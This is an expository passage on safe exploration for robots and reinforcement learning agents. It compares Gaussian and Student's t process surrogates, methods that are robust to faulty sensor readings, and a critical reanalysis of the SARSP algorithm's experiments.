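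Tokmak and colleagues expect the safety function to change most sharply in unsafe regions. They therefore also estimate separate norms for small regions around the measurements, so that sharp changes far away don't make the agent too cautious in its current region. This speeds up exploration, but it doesn't let the agent detect a jump in the safety function just outside the measured region.

### Ground that stops being safe

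The methods so far assume that a state's safety value stays the same. But a sunlit spot near the Moon's poles can later fall into shadow, making it unsafe for a solar-powered rover. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) introduced the ST-SafeMDP algorithm for such cases. It adds time to the kernel, so a reading becomes less informative as it gets older.

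In the running example, one could multiply the kernel by exp(−t²/(2 · 10²)), where t is the number of steps between two readings. Waiting five steps then raises σ as much as moving 0.5 away. With b = 2, the first reading of 1 certifies position 0 for only 4.6 steps, after which the agent needs a new reading. With an ordinary GP, σ there would stay at 0.10 however long the agent waited.

ST-SafeMDP's kernel is the sum of a spatial kernel, a temporal kernel and a product of spatial and temporal kernels. Without the product, the surrogate can represent the whole area getting darker, but not one crater getting darker while a nearby ridge gets lighter.

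SafeMDP's condition for returning to safety also has to change. It requires a route back to states that the agent cleared earlier, which may no longer be safe in a changing environment. ST-SafeMDP instead requires a next move to a state that will still be safe when the agent arrives, even if safety values fall at their known maximum rate. If the lower bound on a state's safety value is 0.5 above the threshold and the value can fall by at most 0.1 per step, the agent can rely on that state for five steps. The algorithm also favours states with high predicted safety, since they are likely to stay safe for longer.

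Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 random grids and on one simulated 200-step Moon mission based on five real images of a polar region. In the table, precision is the share of certified states that were safe, and recall is the share of safe states that the agent certified.

| Measure | ST-SafeMDP | Time, but no product term | Ignores time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grids: failures over 100 simulations | 0 | 25 | 36 |
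| Random grids: precision | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Random grids: recall | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Moon: unsafe actions in one simulation | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Moon: precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Moon: recall | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The failure counts for the two environments have different units. The grid counts appear to be the number of simulations with a failure, because the agent that moved at random scored exactly 100. The Moon counts are the number of unsafe actions in a single mission.

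Ignoring time clearly made the agent less safe and didn't help it find more safe states. ST-SafeMDP had the highest recall in both tests, but it still missed more than half of the safe states in the grid test and about three quarters in the Moon test.

The tests that recorded no failures used settings that don't match the theory. The theorem uses the very large multiplier from Srinivas and colleagues, but the tests used 1.41. On the random grids, the tests assumed that values change by at most 0.1 per square, but neighbouring squares typically differed by about 0.5 if the stated length scale is in squares.

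The paper also gives the prior variances for the Moon settings in square metres and square hours, although the safety value was brightness, on a scale from −0.5 to 1.5. If these variances are read as plain numbers, the prior standard deviation is about 4.7, more than twice the range of brightness. A prior that wide makes the agent cautious wherever it lacks recent readings, which may explain part of its success.

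Adding time to the kernel helps only with gradual change. Wachi and colleagues exclude cliffs, rocks, and hazards that appear suddenly between two steps.

### One wild reading

A faulty sensor can mislead the agent even if the kernel is right. Suppose the true safety value at position 0 is 0.3 and the agent takes two readings there. The first is 0.3, but the second is 5 because of a fault. The next table compares this case with two accurate readings, using the running example's settings and b = 2.

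| | Readings 0.3 and 0.3 | Readings 0.3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| μ at position 0 | 0.30 | 2.64 |
| σ at position 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance certified | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The wild reading raises the prediction to 33 standard deviations above the true value, but σ stays the same because its formula doesn't include the readings' values. So the agent certifies positions up to 1.00 away as safe. With two accurate readings, the surrogate would give the farthest of these positions about a 41% chance of being unsafe.

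Good readings correct this mistake slowly, because each one reduces σ as well as the fault's effect on μ. The true value returns to the interval μ ± 2σ only after about 550 readings at the same position. A reading that is much too low is less dangerous, since it makes the agent avoid safe states.

If the agent refits its kernel settings after each reading, the fault can change σ indirectly. If the only data are two readings of 1, at positions 0 and 0.2, the best-fitting length scale is infinite. If a fault turns the second reading into 2, the best-fitting length scale drops to about 0.21. In the example with readings of 0.3 and 5 at the same position, refitting raises the noise standard deviation from 0.1 to about 3.4. Both changes increase σ and make the agent more cautious, but the refitted settings are still wrong. With so much assumed noise, the agent would learn almost nothing even from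 accurate readings.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, M = yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y, can reveal that the readings don't match the surrogate's assumptions. It averages 2 for two readings that do match, but here it is about 1,100. A designer can have the agent stop and measure again when M is much higher than expected, or use the median of several readings at each position so that a single faulty reading has little effect.

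Most of the uniform bounds also require sub-Gaussian noise, which rules out a sensor that occasionally fails. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) addresses bounds for other kinds of noise, but still assumes a known upper bound on the RKHS norm. Another approach replaces the GP with a Student's t process, in which M directly affects the predicted variance.

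## What does a Student's t surrogate change?

A Student's t process (TP) has the same kernel and mean formula as a GP, but its variance also depends on the values of the readings. The values enter through M, their squared Mahalanobis distance, which averages n for n readings that match the model.

Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, define a TP as a distribution over functions in which any finite set of values follows a multivariate Student's t distribution. With a prior mean of zero, the probability density of n readings is proportional to

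(1 + M/(ν − 2))^(−(ν + n)/2).

The density of a GP is proportional to exp(−M/2), which falls much faster as M grows than the density of a TP with the same covariance. The TP's degrees of freedom, ν, must be greater than 2 for its variance to exist. A smaller ν gives heavier tails, and the TP approaches a GP as ν goes to infinity. In the running example, a first reading of 5 is about 240,000 times less likely than a reading of 0 under a GP, but only about 660 times less likely under a TP with ν = 3.

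After n measurements the posterior is again a TP:

- The mean is μ(x), the same as the GP's.
- The variance is σ²(x) · (ν + M − 2)/(ν + n − 2), where σ²(x) is the GP's variance.
- The degrees of freedom rise to ν + n.

The factor takes very little extra computation. Tracey and Wolpert point out that a program that has already calculated the mean needs only one more sum of n products to get it.

### A GP with an unknown scale

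Shah and colleagues prove that a TP is equivalent to a GP whose whole covariance is multiplied by a single unknown number, s. Before any data arrive, s has a mean of 1 and follows an inverse gamma distribution, with ν controlling its spread. After n readings, its mean is

((ν − 2) · 1 + n · (M/n)) / ((ν − 2) + n),

which is the factor in the posterior variance. This is a weighted average of 1, the scale the designer assumed, and M/n, the scale that the readings suggest. The designer's assumption has the weight of ν − 2 readings. With ν = 3 it counts for only one reading, so the data soon outweigh it.

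Shah and colleagues also derive the TP by treating the whole kernel as random under a prior called an inverse Wishart process. This sounds far more flexible, and they call it surprising that both derivations give the same TP. For a single safety function, the TP therefore makes the same predictions as a GP with one adjustable scale. It doesn't learn a new length scale or a new pattern of correlations from M.

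### Readings that agree and readings that clash

Suppose the agent in the running example has measured positions 0 and 0.5, and the TP has ν = 3. The table shows the predictions for position −0.5 under two possible pairs of readings.

| | Readings 1 and 0.9 | Readings 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.99 | 15.7 |
| Factor on the variance | 0.66 | 5.6 |
| Predicted mean at −0.5 | 0.86 | 2.16 |
| Standard deviation there, GP | 0.34 | 0.34 |
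| Standard deviation there, TP | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Probability of being unsafe, GP | 0.59% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Probability of being unsafe, TP | 0.52% | 0.88% |

A drop from 1 to −1 over half a length scale is very unlikely under this kernel. The GP nevertheless extends the slope to the left and predicts a high safety value at −0.5 with almost no uncertainty. The TP predicts the same value but with more uncertainty, because the steep drop is evidence that the function varies more than the designer assumed.

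When the readings agree, the TP makes the agent less cautious. With readings of 1 and 0.9, position 1 has a 3.0% chance of being unsafe under the GP but only 1.5% under the TP. An agent with a risk limit of 2.3% would therefore avoid position 1 under the GP but enter it under the TP. If the safety function comes from the GP, M is below 2 in 63% of cases after two readings, and the TP then has a smaller standard deviation than the correct model.

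The readings also have to agree with the prior mean. After a single reading at position 0, the factor is 0.52 for a reading of 0.2, almost exactly 1 for a reading of 1, and 12.9 for a reading of 5. The large factor gives useful protection. With b = 2 and a reading of 5, the TP certifies positions only up to 0.62 away, compared with 1.40 for the GP. However large a single reading is, the TP never certifies a position more than 0.63 away, because the standard deviation grows with the mean.

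The small factor is a problem because the prior mean in this example equals the safety threshold. A barely safe reading of 0.2 is therefore close to the prior mean, and it lowers the model's variance everywhere. Under a variance cap of 0.1, the GP let the agent go 0.31 from the measured position whatever the reading was. The TP lets it go 0.45 after a reading of 0.2, to a position that has a 23% chance of being unsafe under the TP itself. After a much safer reading of 5, the TP lets it go nowhere. The designer can avoid allowing more exploration after the less safe reading by using the lower-bound rule or by setting the prior mean well below the threshold.

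### Where heavy tails add caution

The TP also changes the multiplier b that matches a given risk. With ν = 3, one reading gives a posterior with 4 degrees of freedom. The next table compares this posterior with a Gaussian one and applies both to the first reading of 1, where their standard deviations are almost identical.

| Highest admitted risk | b, Gaussian | b, 4 degrees of freedom | Distance certified, GP | Distance certified, TP |
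|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 1.51 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 1.96 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.07 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

At a risk limit of 5%, the heavy-tailed model is less cautious than the Gaussian one, because a Student's t distribution has more probability near the centre and in the far tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, and less in between. The two models give the same multiplier at a risk of about 2.5%, so switching to a TP hardly changes the risk allowed by the common rule b = 2. With b = 1.41, the value used for the Mars rover, the highest risk allowed is 5.8% under the TP and 7.9% under the GP. With b = 3 it is 0.66% under the TP instead of 0.13%, and with b = 6.1 it is about 1 in 2,000 instead of less than 1 in a billion.

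These multipliers are in units of standard deviations, whereas statistical tables usually give Student's t quantiles in units of a smaller scale parameter. To convert a tabulated value, the designer has to multiply it by √((ν′ − 2)/ν′), where ν′ = ν + n is the updated degrees of freedom. For example, the 95% value for 4 degrees of freedom changes from 2.13 to 1.51. As printed, Tracey and Wolpert's posterior formula uses the original ν instead of ν + n, which would make the intervals 18% too narrow after one reading with ν = 3.

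The effect of the tails fades as the agent collects data. At a risk of 0.1%, b falls from 5.07 after one reading to 3.54 after ten and 3.14 after a hundred, close to the Gaussian value of 3.09. By then the surrogate is essentially a GP with a rescaled variance. If the designer has set a strict risk limit, heavy tails therefore add the most caution at the start of exploration.

Student's t processes (TPs) also make mistakes cluster. Under a TP, extreme values at different states tend to occur together, even when the values are uncorrelated, because they all share the scale s. Shah and colleagues call this tail dependence. For the same risk per state, an agent would then finish more runs without entering an unsafe state, but a run that goes wrong would tend to contain several failures.

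### Choosing the degrees of freedom

A designer can choose ν by maximising the marginal likelihood, as with the kernel settings. Tracey and Wolpert advise limiting the range of ν, since the variance is infinite for ν up to 2 and the kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is infinite for ν up to 4. They fixed ν at 5 and 11 in their experiments.

One run contains little information about ν. All the readings share one scale, so for a given kernel the likelihood of ν depends on the data only through n and M. The agent would have to see many separate safety functions to learn how often the assumed scale is badly wrong. For a single map, ν is better understood as how much the designer trusts the prior variance.

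Van der Herten, Couckuyt and Dhaene (2016) fitted ν to the data in *Hypervolume-based Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization with Student-t Processes*. They expected the TP to do at least as well as a GP, because the fit can make ν so large that the two models coincide. On a three-objective test problem with mild noise, the fitted GPs modelled much of the variation as measurement noise, while the fitted TPs had a lower ν and little noise. Over ten repetitions, the TPs reached a good set of solutions with about 30% as many evaluations as the GPs.

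Tracey and Wolpert also found that TPs outperformed GPs in searches for the minimum of two standard test functions, and did somewhat better on a simulated wing design. Every point in these searches was safe to evaluate. The results show that a variance that responds to the data can help find good options, but they don't show whether the lower confidence bound is reliable.

### One factor for the whole map

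With the same kernel settings, a faulty reading shifts the means of a TP and a GP equally. In the earlier example, the readings at position 0 are 0.3 and 5 and the true value is 0.3, and both models predict 2.64. But the TP's variance with ν = 3 is about 370 times the GP's, so σ at position 0 rises from 0.07 to 1.36. With b = 2, the agent certifies no positions as safe using the TP, whereas it certifies positions up to 1.00 away using the GP.

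The same factor applies to every state, however far from the fault. At position 10, about which these readings contain no information, σ rises from 1 to 19. After 98 more good readings at position 0, σ is still nearly five times too large everywhere. With b = 2, the agent can then certify only positions up to 0.04 away, compared with 0.15 under a GP without the fault. The TP averages over differences between places, so it can't represent a sensor that is unreliable in one place and accurate in another, or terrain that is rough on one side of the map and smooth on the other.

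A single factor also corrects only part of the error from a wrong length scale. Suppose the true length scale is 1 but the surrogate assumes 2, and the agent measures at positions 0 and 0.5. M then averages 4.1 instead of 2, so a TP with ν = 3 multiplies the variance by 1.7 on average. But matching the variance of a GP with the correct length scale at position 1 would require a factor of 2.8.

In practice the two models rarely have the same kernel settings, because the designer fits the settings to the data using each model's marginal likelihood, and these likelihoods differ. For the readings 0.3 and 5, M lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 556 for the GP but only 18 for the TP. An outlier therefore influences the TP's settings less, and the TP's fitted mean can be better than the GP's.

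Shah and colleagues tested this on 100 functions drawn from a GP, with independent Student's t noise added. With each model's settings inferred, the mean squared error was 5.69 for the TP and 9.53 for the GP. The TP had the lower error on three of their five data sets, although they claim all five in the caption of their results. It had the higher predictive likelihood on every set, including the one drawn from a GP with Gaussian noise. A higher likelihood suggests better uncertainty estimates overall, but a safety test depends on the lower tail, and they didn't report how often the true value fell below a lower bound.

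### Noise that shares the scale

Measurement noise is harder to include in a TP than in a GP. A GP plus Gaussian noise still has exact formulas, because the sum of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian. Adding two independent Student's t variables doesn't give another Student's t variable, and the density of the sum has no simple formula. Shah and colleagues report that Rasmussen and Williams dismissed the TP for practical use for this reason.

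They solve this by including the noise in the kernel, adding σₙ² to the diagonal of K as in the formula for M. Van der Herten and colleagues do the same. The function and the noise are then uncorrelated but not independent, since the unknown scale s multiplies both. If the noise is larger than expected, the model's estimate of how much the safety function varies also increases.

This can mislead an agent even if its sensor works well. Suppose the designer assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1 but the true value is 0.05. The agent takes a hundred readings at position 0, where the safety value is 1. With ν = 3, M is about 26 instead of 100, and the TP multiplies every variance by 0.26. At position 3, where the agent has almost no information, σ falls from 1 to 0.51. With b = 2, the agent now certifies positions up to about 0.8 away, compared with 0.47 under the GP. The TP has become more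 confident about unexplored terrain because the sensor is more precise than assumed, even though the sensor's precision is unrelated to how rough that terrain is. A designer who uses a TP therefore needs a good estimate of the ratio between noise and prior variance, which the scale s does not change.

### Models that discount faulty readings

If the main worry is a faulty sensor, the designer can keep the GP for the safety function and change only the noise model. In *Robust Gaussian Process Regression with a Student-t Likelihood*, Jylänki, Vanhatalo and Vehtari (2011) assume that each reading has independent Student's t noise, which is equivalent to giving each reading a separate unknown noise variance. An outlying reading can then have a large variance without affecting the others, and its influence on the prediction approaches zero as it moves further from the rest.

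If the readings are 0.3 and 5, a Student's t model practically ignores the 5, because the prior makes a true value near 0.3 far more plausible. A faulty reading closer to the true value is harder to recognise. If the readings are 0.3 and 1.5, with a noise scale of 0.1, the posterior has a peak near each reading, and the true value is about three times as likely to be near 0.3 as near 1.5. The posterior mean is about 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.5. The lower-bound rule with b = 2 would therefore reject position 0, although the safety value is positive at both peaks.

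The posterior also has no exact formula. Jylänki and colleagues use expectation propagation, which approximates the effect of each reading with a Gaussian and repeatedly adjusts these Gaussians until they are consistent. With Student's t noise, the adjustments may never converge, so Jylänki and colleagues switch to a slower procedure in difficult cases. They warn that an alternative, the factorising variational approximation, tends to underestimate uncertainty, which would be dangerous in a safety test.

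Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Conjugate Gaussian Process Regression*, avoid the iterative approximation. Their method keeps exact formulas like those of a GP but replaces the noise variance of each reading y with

σₙ² · (1 + (y − m)²/c²),

where m is the prior mean at that position and c is a distance beyond which readings start to look suspicious. It also shifts each reading slightly, by at most σₙ²/c. With c = 1, the readings 0.3 and 5 have noise variances of 0.011 and 0.26. The prediction at position 0 is then about 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the agent certifies positions up to about 0.2 away. If the fault had produced 50 instead of 5, the prediction would be about 0.3, because a larger fault has less influence. Altamirano and colleagues prove that the effect of one bad reading on the posterior is bounded, whereas for an ordinary GP it grows with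 the square of the error.

The default rule for c is less suitable for an agent that has just started. It sets c to the 95th percentile of the readings' distances from the prior mean, which assumes that at most 5% of readings are faulty. With only the readings 0.3 and 5, that percentile is close to 5, so the method barely discounts the faulty reading and predicts about 1.9.

They compared the methods on artificial and real data sets, making 10% of the observations faulty. The table shows the average absolute prediction error for two of the data sets.

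| Data and faults | Ordinary GP | GP with Student's t noise | Altamirano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, no faults | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Artificial function, faults all downward | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Artificial function, faults in both directions | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Yacht data, no faults | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Yacht data, faults all downward | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
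| Yacht data, faults in both directions | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Student's t noise is symmetric, which helps to explain why it does worse when all the faults go the same way. It was also slower to train, taking 34 seconds on a data set about the energy use of buildings, compared with 4.6 for the new method and 3.8 for an ordinary GP. The reported errors measure only the quality of the mean, so they don't show whether either robust method gives reliable intervals.

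Discounting surprising readings can be dangerous in safe exploration, because a surprisingly low reading may be a true warning. If the prior mean is 0 and the agent measures −3, Altamirano and colleagues' formula with c = 1 makes that reading's noise variance ten times as large. They note that a designer can choose a weighting that discounts deviations in only one direction. For a safety value, the weighting should discount only surprisingly high readings, so that low readings keep their full weight.

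### Extending the guarantee to a TP

Each risk calculated above applies to a single state and step. There appears to be no published uniform bound for a TP. Recent TP research has had other aims. For example, *Sparse Variational Student-t Processes for Heavy-tailed Modeling* (2024) starts from the same posterior and develops an approximation suited to larger data sets.

Related results cover parts of the problem. Capone and colleagues handle unknown kernel settings by using a range of length scales, though still within a GP. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) gives confidence bounds for when the agent has to estimate the noise variance. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives confidence intervals for safe optimisation under several kinds of noise, including heavy-tailed noise that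 varies from place to place. According to that paper, the earlier methods it discusses for heavy-tailed noise had not been applied to safe optimisation.

A Bayesian bound for the TP itself seems achievable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proves a uniform bound for a GP on the prediction error divided by both the posterior standard deviation and a slowly varying logarithmic term. Multiplying the whole covariance by s does not change this ratio. A multiplier b that is valid for the GP should therefore also be valid for a TP, provided the agent uses √s · σ with a high enough value of s. The agent can get that value from the posterior distribution of s, since (ν + M − 2)/s follows a chi-squared distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom.

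For the readings 1 and 0.9 with ν = 3, s is below 1.74 with 95% probability. The uniform interval would then be √1.74 ≈ 1.32 times as wide as the GP's, although the TP's standard deviation is 18% smaller. Two readings that agree lower the best estimate of the scale, but the scale could still be high. The 5% chance that s is higher than 1.74 would also add to the total failure probability, and the agent would have to divide it among the time steps.

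This argument works only if the safety function behaves like a draw from the TP. For a fixed function with a known norm bound B, the TP offers no improvement. Its mean is the same as the GP's, so existing theorems bound the error by b times the GP's σ. If a designer uses the TP's larger or smaller standard deviation instead, b must change by the inverse factor to keep the guarantee, which leaves the interval unchanged.

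## Did the Student's t surrogate make a learning agent safer?

In *Hybrid Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hickman, Lu and Prince (2025) built a reinforcement learning agent that can use either a Student's t process (TP) or a Gaussian process (GP) as its surrogate. The agent entered unsafe states 40% less often with the TP than with the GP. They attribute the difference to the TP's heavy tails and data-dependent variance, but other explanations fit their results at least as well.

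The project began with SafeMDP, the rover's algorithm. In an earlier poster, *Ensuring safe state space exploration of a Markov decision process*, Hickman planned to replace SafeMDP's GP with a similar model that handles outliers better, and to build on SafeMDP's guarantees. The published algorithm, SARSP (Safe and Robust Stochastic Process), keeps little of SafeMDP. It has no safety theorem, does not require the agent to have a way back, and sometimes lets the agent make a move that has failed the safety test.

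### How SARSP chooses a move

SARSP has one surrogate for the reward and another for what Hickman and colleagues call the cost. In their experiments, this "cost" is the distance from the agent to the nearest unsafe state, so higher values are safer, and the safety threshold is 1. The "total cost" in their results is instead the number of times the agent entered an unsafe state.

The agent trains on recorded moves before deployment and keeps learning afterwards. Each decision works as follows:

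1. Draw 100 random records from the data, and add up to 10 from the current state. Both surrogates base their predictions on these records.
2. Rule out every move on a list of moves known to lead into unsafe states.
3. Keep the moves with a predicted distance of at least 1 and a variance no higher than a fixed cap.
4. Make the move with the highest predicted reward among those that remain. If none remain, make the move with the highest predicted reward anyway, as long as it isn't on the list.
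5. Add the move to the list if it led into an unsafe state. Store the measured distance and refit the model if the surrogate had predicted a safe distance or was more certain about this move than about any other.

The variance cap has the weakness described earlier, but the fallback in step 4 is a bigger problem. Suppose the cap is 0.25 and the surrogates make these predictions:

| Move | Predicted distance to danger | Variance | Predicted reward |
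|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 0.10 | −4 |
| Left | 1.8 | 0.20 | −5 |
| Down | 1.5 | 0.60 | −3 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.10 | −2 |

Up and left pass the test, and the agent goes up. If every variance were three times as large, no move would pass, and the agent would go right, towards the square it predicts to be closest to danger. More uncertainty can therefore disable SARSP's safety test, whereas in SafeMDP it shrinks the certified set and makes the agent more cautious.

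Hickman and colleagues accept this because a violation shows the agent where a new unsafe state is, which may reduce violations later. That makes sense if violations do little harm, but an agent that must never enter an unsafe state can't learn this way. SARSP could have kept the agent where it was instead. "No operation" is the initial choice in the pseudocode, but the fallback always replaces it before the agent acts.

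### The experiment

The test imitates a warehouse robot whose surroundings change between missions. An agent on a square grid has to reach a goal while avoiding randomly placed unsafe squares. Each episode has a new random start and goal, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken as many steps as the grid has squares. Entering an unsafe square counts as a violation but doesn't end the episode.

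Hickman and colleagues first collected training data by having the agent move at random. They turned 20%, 30% or 40% of the records into outliers by multiplying them by 40, 60 or 80. After training, they moved 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of the unsafe squares to new, fixed positions and let the agent run for 250 episodes.

They call this relocation a covariate shift. The term usually means that the distribution of inputs changes while the function from inputs to outputs stays the same. Here the function changes too, because a square that was four steps from danger during training may be next to it afterwards. Neither surrogate becomes less certain about that square until new readings arrive. ST-SafeMDP, the algorithm for changing terrain, handles this by giving old readings less weight, but SARSP keeps using the old records.

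Both versions of the agent used a squared exponential kernel, and the TP had ν = 3. The three outlier sizes, three outlier shares and five degrees of change make 45 combinations of settings. Each model had 45 runs, so it apparently ran once per combination.

| Average over 45 runs | TP | GP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 35.1 | 58.5 |
| Standard deviation of violations between runs | 10.1 | 2.3 |
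| Episodes that reached the goal | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Reward per episode | −75.8 | −129.9 |
| Steps per episode | 25.2 | 37.5 |

Hickman and colleagues describe 35 and 58 as violations per episode, but their tables imply that these are totals for a run of 250 episodes. The average per episode is 0.141 for the TP and 0.234 for the GP, which gives those totals when multiplied by 250. An agent that takes 25 steps per episode also couldn't commit 35 violations in one. The agent entered an unsafe square about once every seven episodes with the TP and once every four with the GP.

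The TP agent also learned faster. In the runs Hickman and colleagues graph with the smallest and rarest outliers, its violations settled at a low level within 50 episodes, while the GP agent's took more than 100. With the largest and most frequent outliers, the TP agent eventually stopped entering unsafe squares, but the GP agent sometimes still entered them in the last episodes.

The difference in violations is about 15 times its standard error, far too large to be due to chance if the runs were independent. But all 45 runs may have used the same map or the same sequence of starts and goals, in which case they provide much less evidence than 45 separate tests would. Each combination was also run only once, so the results don't measure how much the outcome varies when the settings stay the same.

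### Fewer violations, but also fewer steps

The TP agent took a third fewer steps than the GP agent, so it had fewer chances to enter an unsafe square. Dividing average steps by average violations gives one violation every 179 steps for the TP agent and one every 160 for the GP agent. The TP agent's violation rate per step was therefore only about 11% lower.

Hickman and colleagues list six pairs of runs in detail, and the result per step is mixed:

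| Unsafe squares moved | Violations, TP | Violations, GP | Steps per violation, TP | Steps per violation, GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 58 | 209 | 148 |
| 4 | 31 | 58 | 252 | 205 |
| 6 | 44 | 59 | 143 | 211 |
| 8 (30% outliers) | 38 | 56 | 225 | 185 |
| 8 (40% outliers) | 42 | 59 | 127 | 162 |
| 10 | 39 | 58 | 169 | 163 |

The TP agent had at least 25% fewer violations than the GP agent in all six pairs. Hickman and colleagues claim at least 29%, but they divide by the average of the two totals instead of the GP agent's total. In two pairs, however, the TP agent had more violations per step.

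The lower total of violations may not come from better safety judgments. SARSP also uses a surrogate for the reward, and Hickman and colleagues changed both surrogates at once. A better reward model would make the agent head more directly for the goal, which would reduce violations even if its safety model were no better. The lower total is still a benefit, because a robot that reaches its goal by a shorter route is safer as well as faster.

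The difference in reward isn't independent evidence either. The agent receives a negative, distance-based reward at every step, so longer episodes score worse. The average reward per step is −3.0 for the TP and −3.5 for the GP, and most of the gap in total reward comes from the number of steps.

### What the heavy tails could contribute

Hickman and colleagues support their choice of the TP by comparing how fast Student's t and Gaussian densities fall. Far out in the tail, multiplying the distance from the centre by λ multiplies a Student's t density by λ^(−1−ν), which is 0.0016 for λ = 5 and ν = 3. For a Gaussian density, this factor goes to zero. The analysis is correct, but SARSP never calculates a tail probability. It compares the variance with a cap, and the TP's variance is the GP's variance multiplied by a single factor.

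A GP can get nearly the same result by fitting its overall scale, v. Suppose the designer chooses v, the length scale and the ratio of noise to prior variance by maximising the marginal likelihood of n readings. M is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the previous section. For any length scale and noise ratio, the best v makes M equal to n for a GP and n(ν − 2)/ν for a TP. Both are constants, and once v takes its best value, the two likelihoods favour exactly the same length scale and noise ratio. The two models therefore make the same mean predictions. The TP's v is ν/(ν − 2) times the GP's, but the factor on its posterior variance almost cancels this, leaving a ratio of

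TP variance / GP variance = (ν + n)/(ν + n − 2).

SARSP uses at most 110 records for a prediction. With that many records and ν = 3, the ratio is 113/111, so the TP's variance is 1.8% larger. A difference that small could hardly change which moves pass the cap, let alone prevent 40% of violations.

Something must have made the two models differ in the experiment, possibly a fixed overall scale. Hickman and colleagues say they optimised the kernel parameters but don't list them. If the scale was fixed, only the TP could adapt to the size of the readings, so the experiment compared a TP with an adjustable scale to a GP with a fixed one. The models can also differ if the optimiser stops before it reaches the best settings. Preuss and von Toussaint (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Surrogate Modeling of Ion–Solid Interaction Simulations*, found that the two models differ most clearly in the marginal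 likelihood of the kernel settings, which is broader for the TP when the data contain outliers. An optimiser that stops early could therefore reach different settings for the two models.

SARSP also predicts from a random sample instead of all the data used for fitting. If 30% of the records are outliers, a sample of 100 contains 30 outliers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. Outliers account for most of M, so the TP's variance for the same square can change by 15% or more between decisions, depending on which records the program draws. The GP's variance does not depend on the values drawn.

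Hickman and colleagues also prefer the TP because, they say, it allows the noise to vary from place to place. But their formula adds the same noise variance to every reading and multiplies the variance at every state by the same factor. As printed, the formula also calculates M from the training readings and the covariance matrix of the test points, and the dimensions of these two usually differ. The standard formula uses the covariance matrix of the measured states.

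However, the TP may be more robust in practice than its formula suggests. *Practical Bayesian optimization in the presence of outliers* (2017) describes a surprising earlier result in which a TP with the noise in its kernel behaved much like a model with heavy-tailed noise, which can reject individual outliers. The same paper repeats advice to set ν to at least 4, and Hickman and colleagues cite a similar recommendation before choosing 3. The choice makes little difference to the tails of the predictions, because the degrees of freedom rise to 113 after 110 readings.

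### Outliers that left the map

Hickman and colleagues created outliers by multiplying each chosen record's position as well as its value, so the outliers don't resemble readings from a faulty distance sensor. With a factor of 60, a reading of 3 at square (3, 4) becomes a reading of 180 at (180, 240), which is 295 squares away. Unless the length scale is very large, the kernel gives this record no correlation with any square on the grid, so the record has no direct effect on the predictions there.

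It can still have an indirect effect through the fitted settings. The surrogate has to fit readings in the hundreds, spread over an area far larger than the grid, and this can distort its length scale and variance. With a TP, these readings also raise M and therefore the variance on the grid. The experiment doesn't test the earlier case of a wild reading at a known position.

Discarding records with impossible values would also have removed nearly all of these outliers. The smallest multiplier is 40, so on a 10 by 10 grid almost every altered record lies off the map. Most of the altered distances are impossible too, since two squares on such a grid are at most 12.7 apart. A GP fitted without the impossible records would be an obvious baseline, but Hickman and colleagues didn't include one.

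If the outliers stayed in place, other models might do better than both a GP and a TP. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions*, extended the robust GP of Altamirano and colleagues. A reading y counts fully if it lies within a distance L of a reference value g. Beyond that, the model multiplies its noise variance by

1 + (|y − g| − L)²/c²,

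where c sets how quickly the reading loses influence. With L = 2, c = 1 and g = 0, a reading of 1.5 has its normal noise variance, while a reading of 5 has ten times as much. Without outliers, the model behaves like an ordinary GP as long as L is large enough. Ezzerg and colleagues prove that an optimiser using this model still finds good options when a limited number of readings are arbitrarily wrong.

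In their test on a standard one-dimensional function with corrupted readings, methods based on GPs and on TPs both accumulated larger losses than those based on the robust GP. The test measured optimisation performance, so it doesn't show how often a safety check would fail.

### A safety test that may have made no difference

The GP agent had between 56 and 59 violations in all six listed runs, whether 2 or 10 unsafe squares had moved. Over all 45 runs, the standard deviation was 2.3, compared with the roughly 7.6 expected by chance if violations happened independently. The TP agent's violations instead increased with the number of moved squares, then levelled off.

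Hickman and colleagues conclude that the GP adapts poorly and is therefore consistently bad. A more specific explanation is that the GP agent nearly always used the fallback. Readings in the hundreds could make the GP's variance so large that no move meets the cap. The agent would then choose moves by predicted reward alone, and relocating the unsafe squares would make little difference. The list of unsafe moves would also limit the total number of dangerous moves, because the agent avoids each one after making it once. The learning curve can therefore flatten out even if the safety surrogate contributes nothing.

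If the cap were so loose that every move passed, the agent would behave the same way, choosing the move with the highest predicted reward among all those not on the list. The small variation in the GP's violations therefore suggests that the safety test had little influence, but we can't tell from it whether the test was too strict or too lenient.

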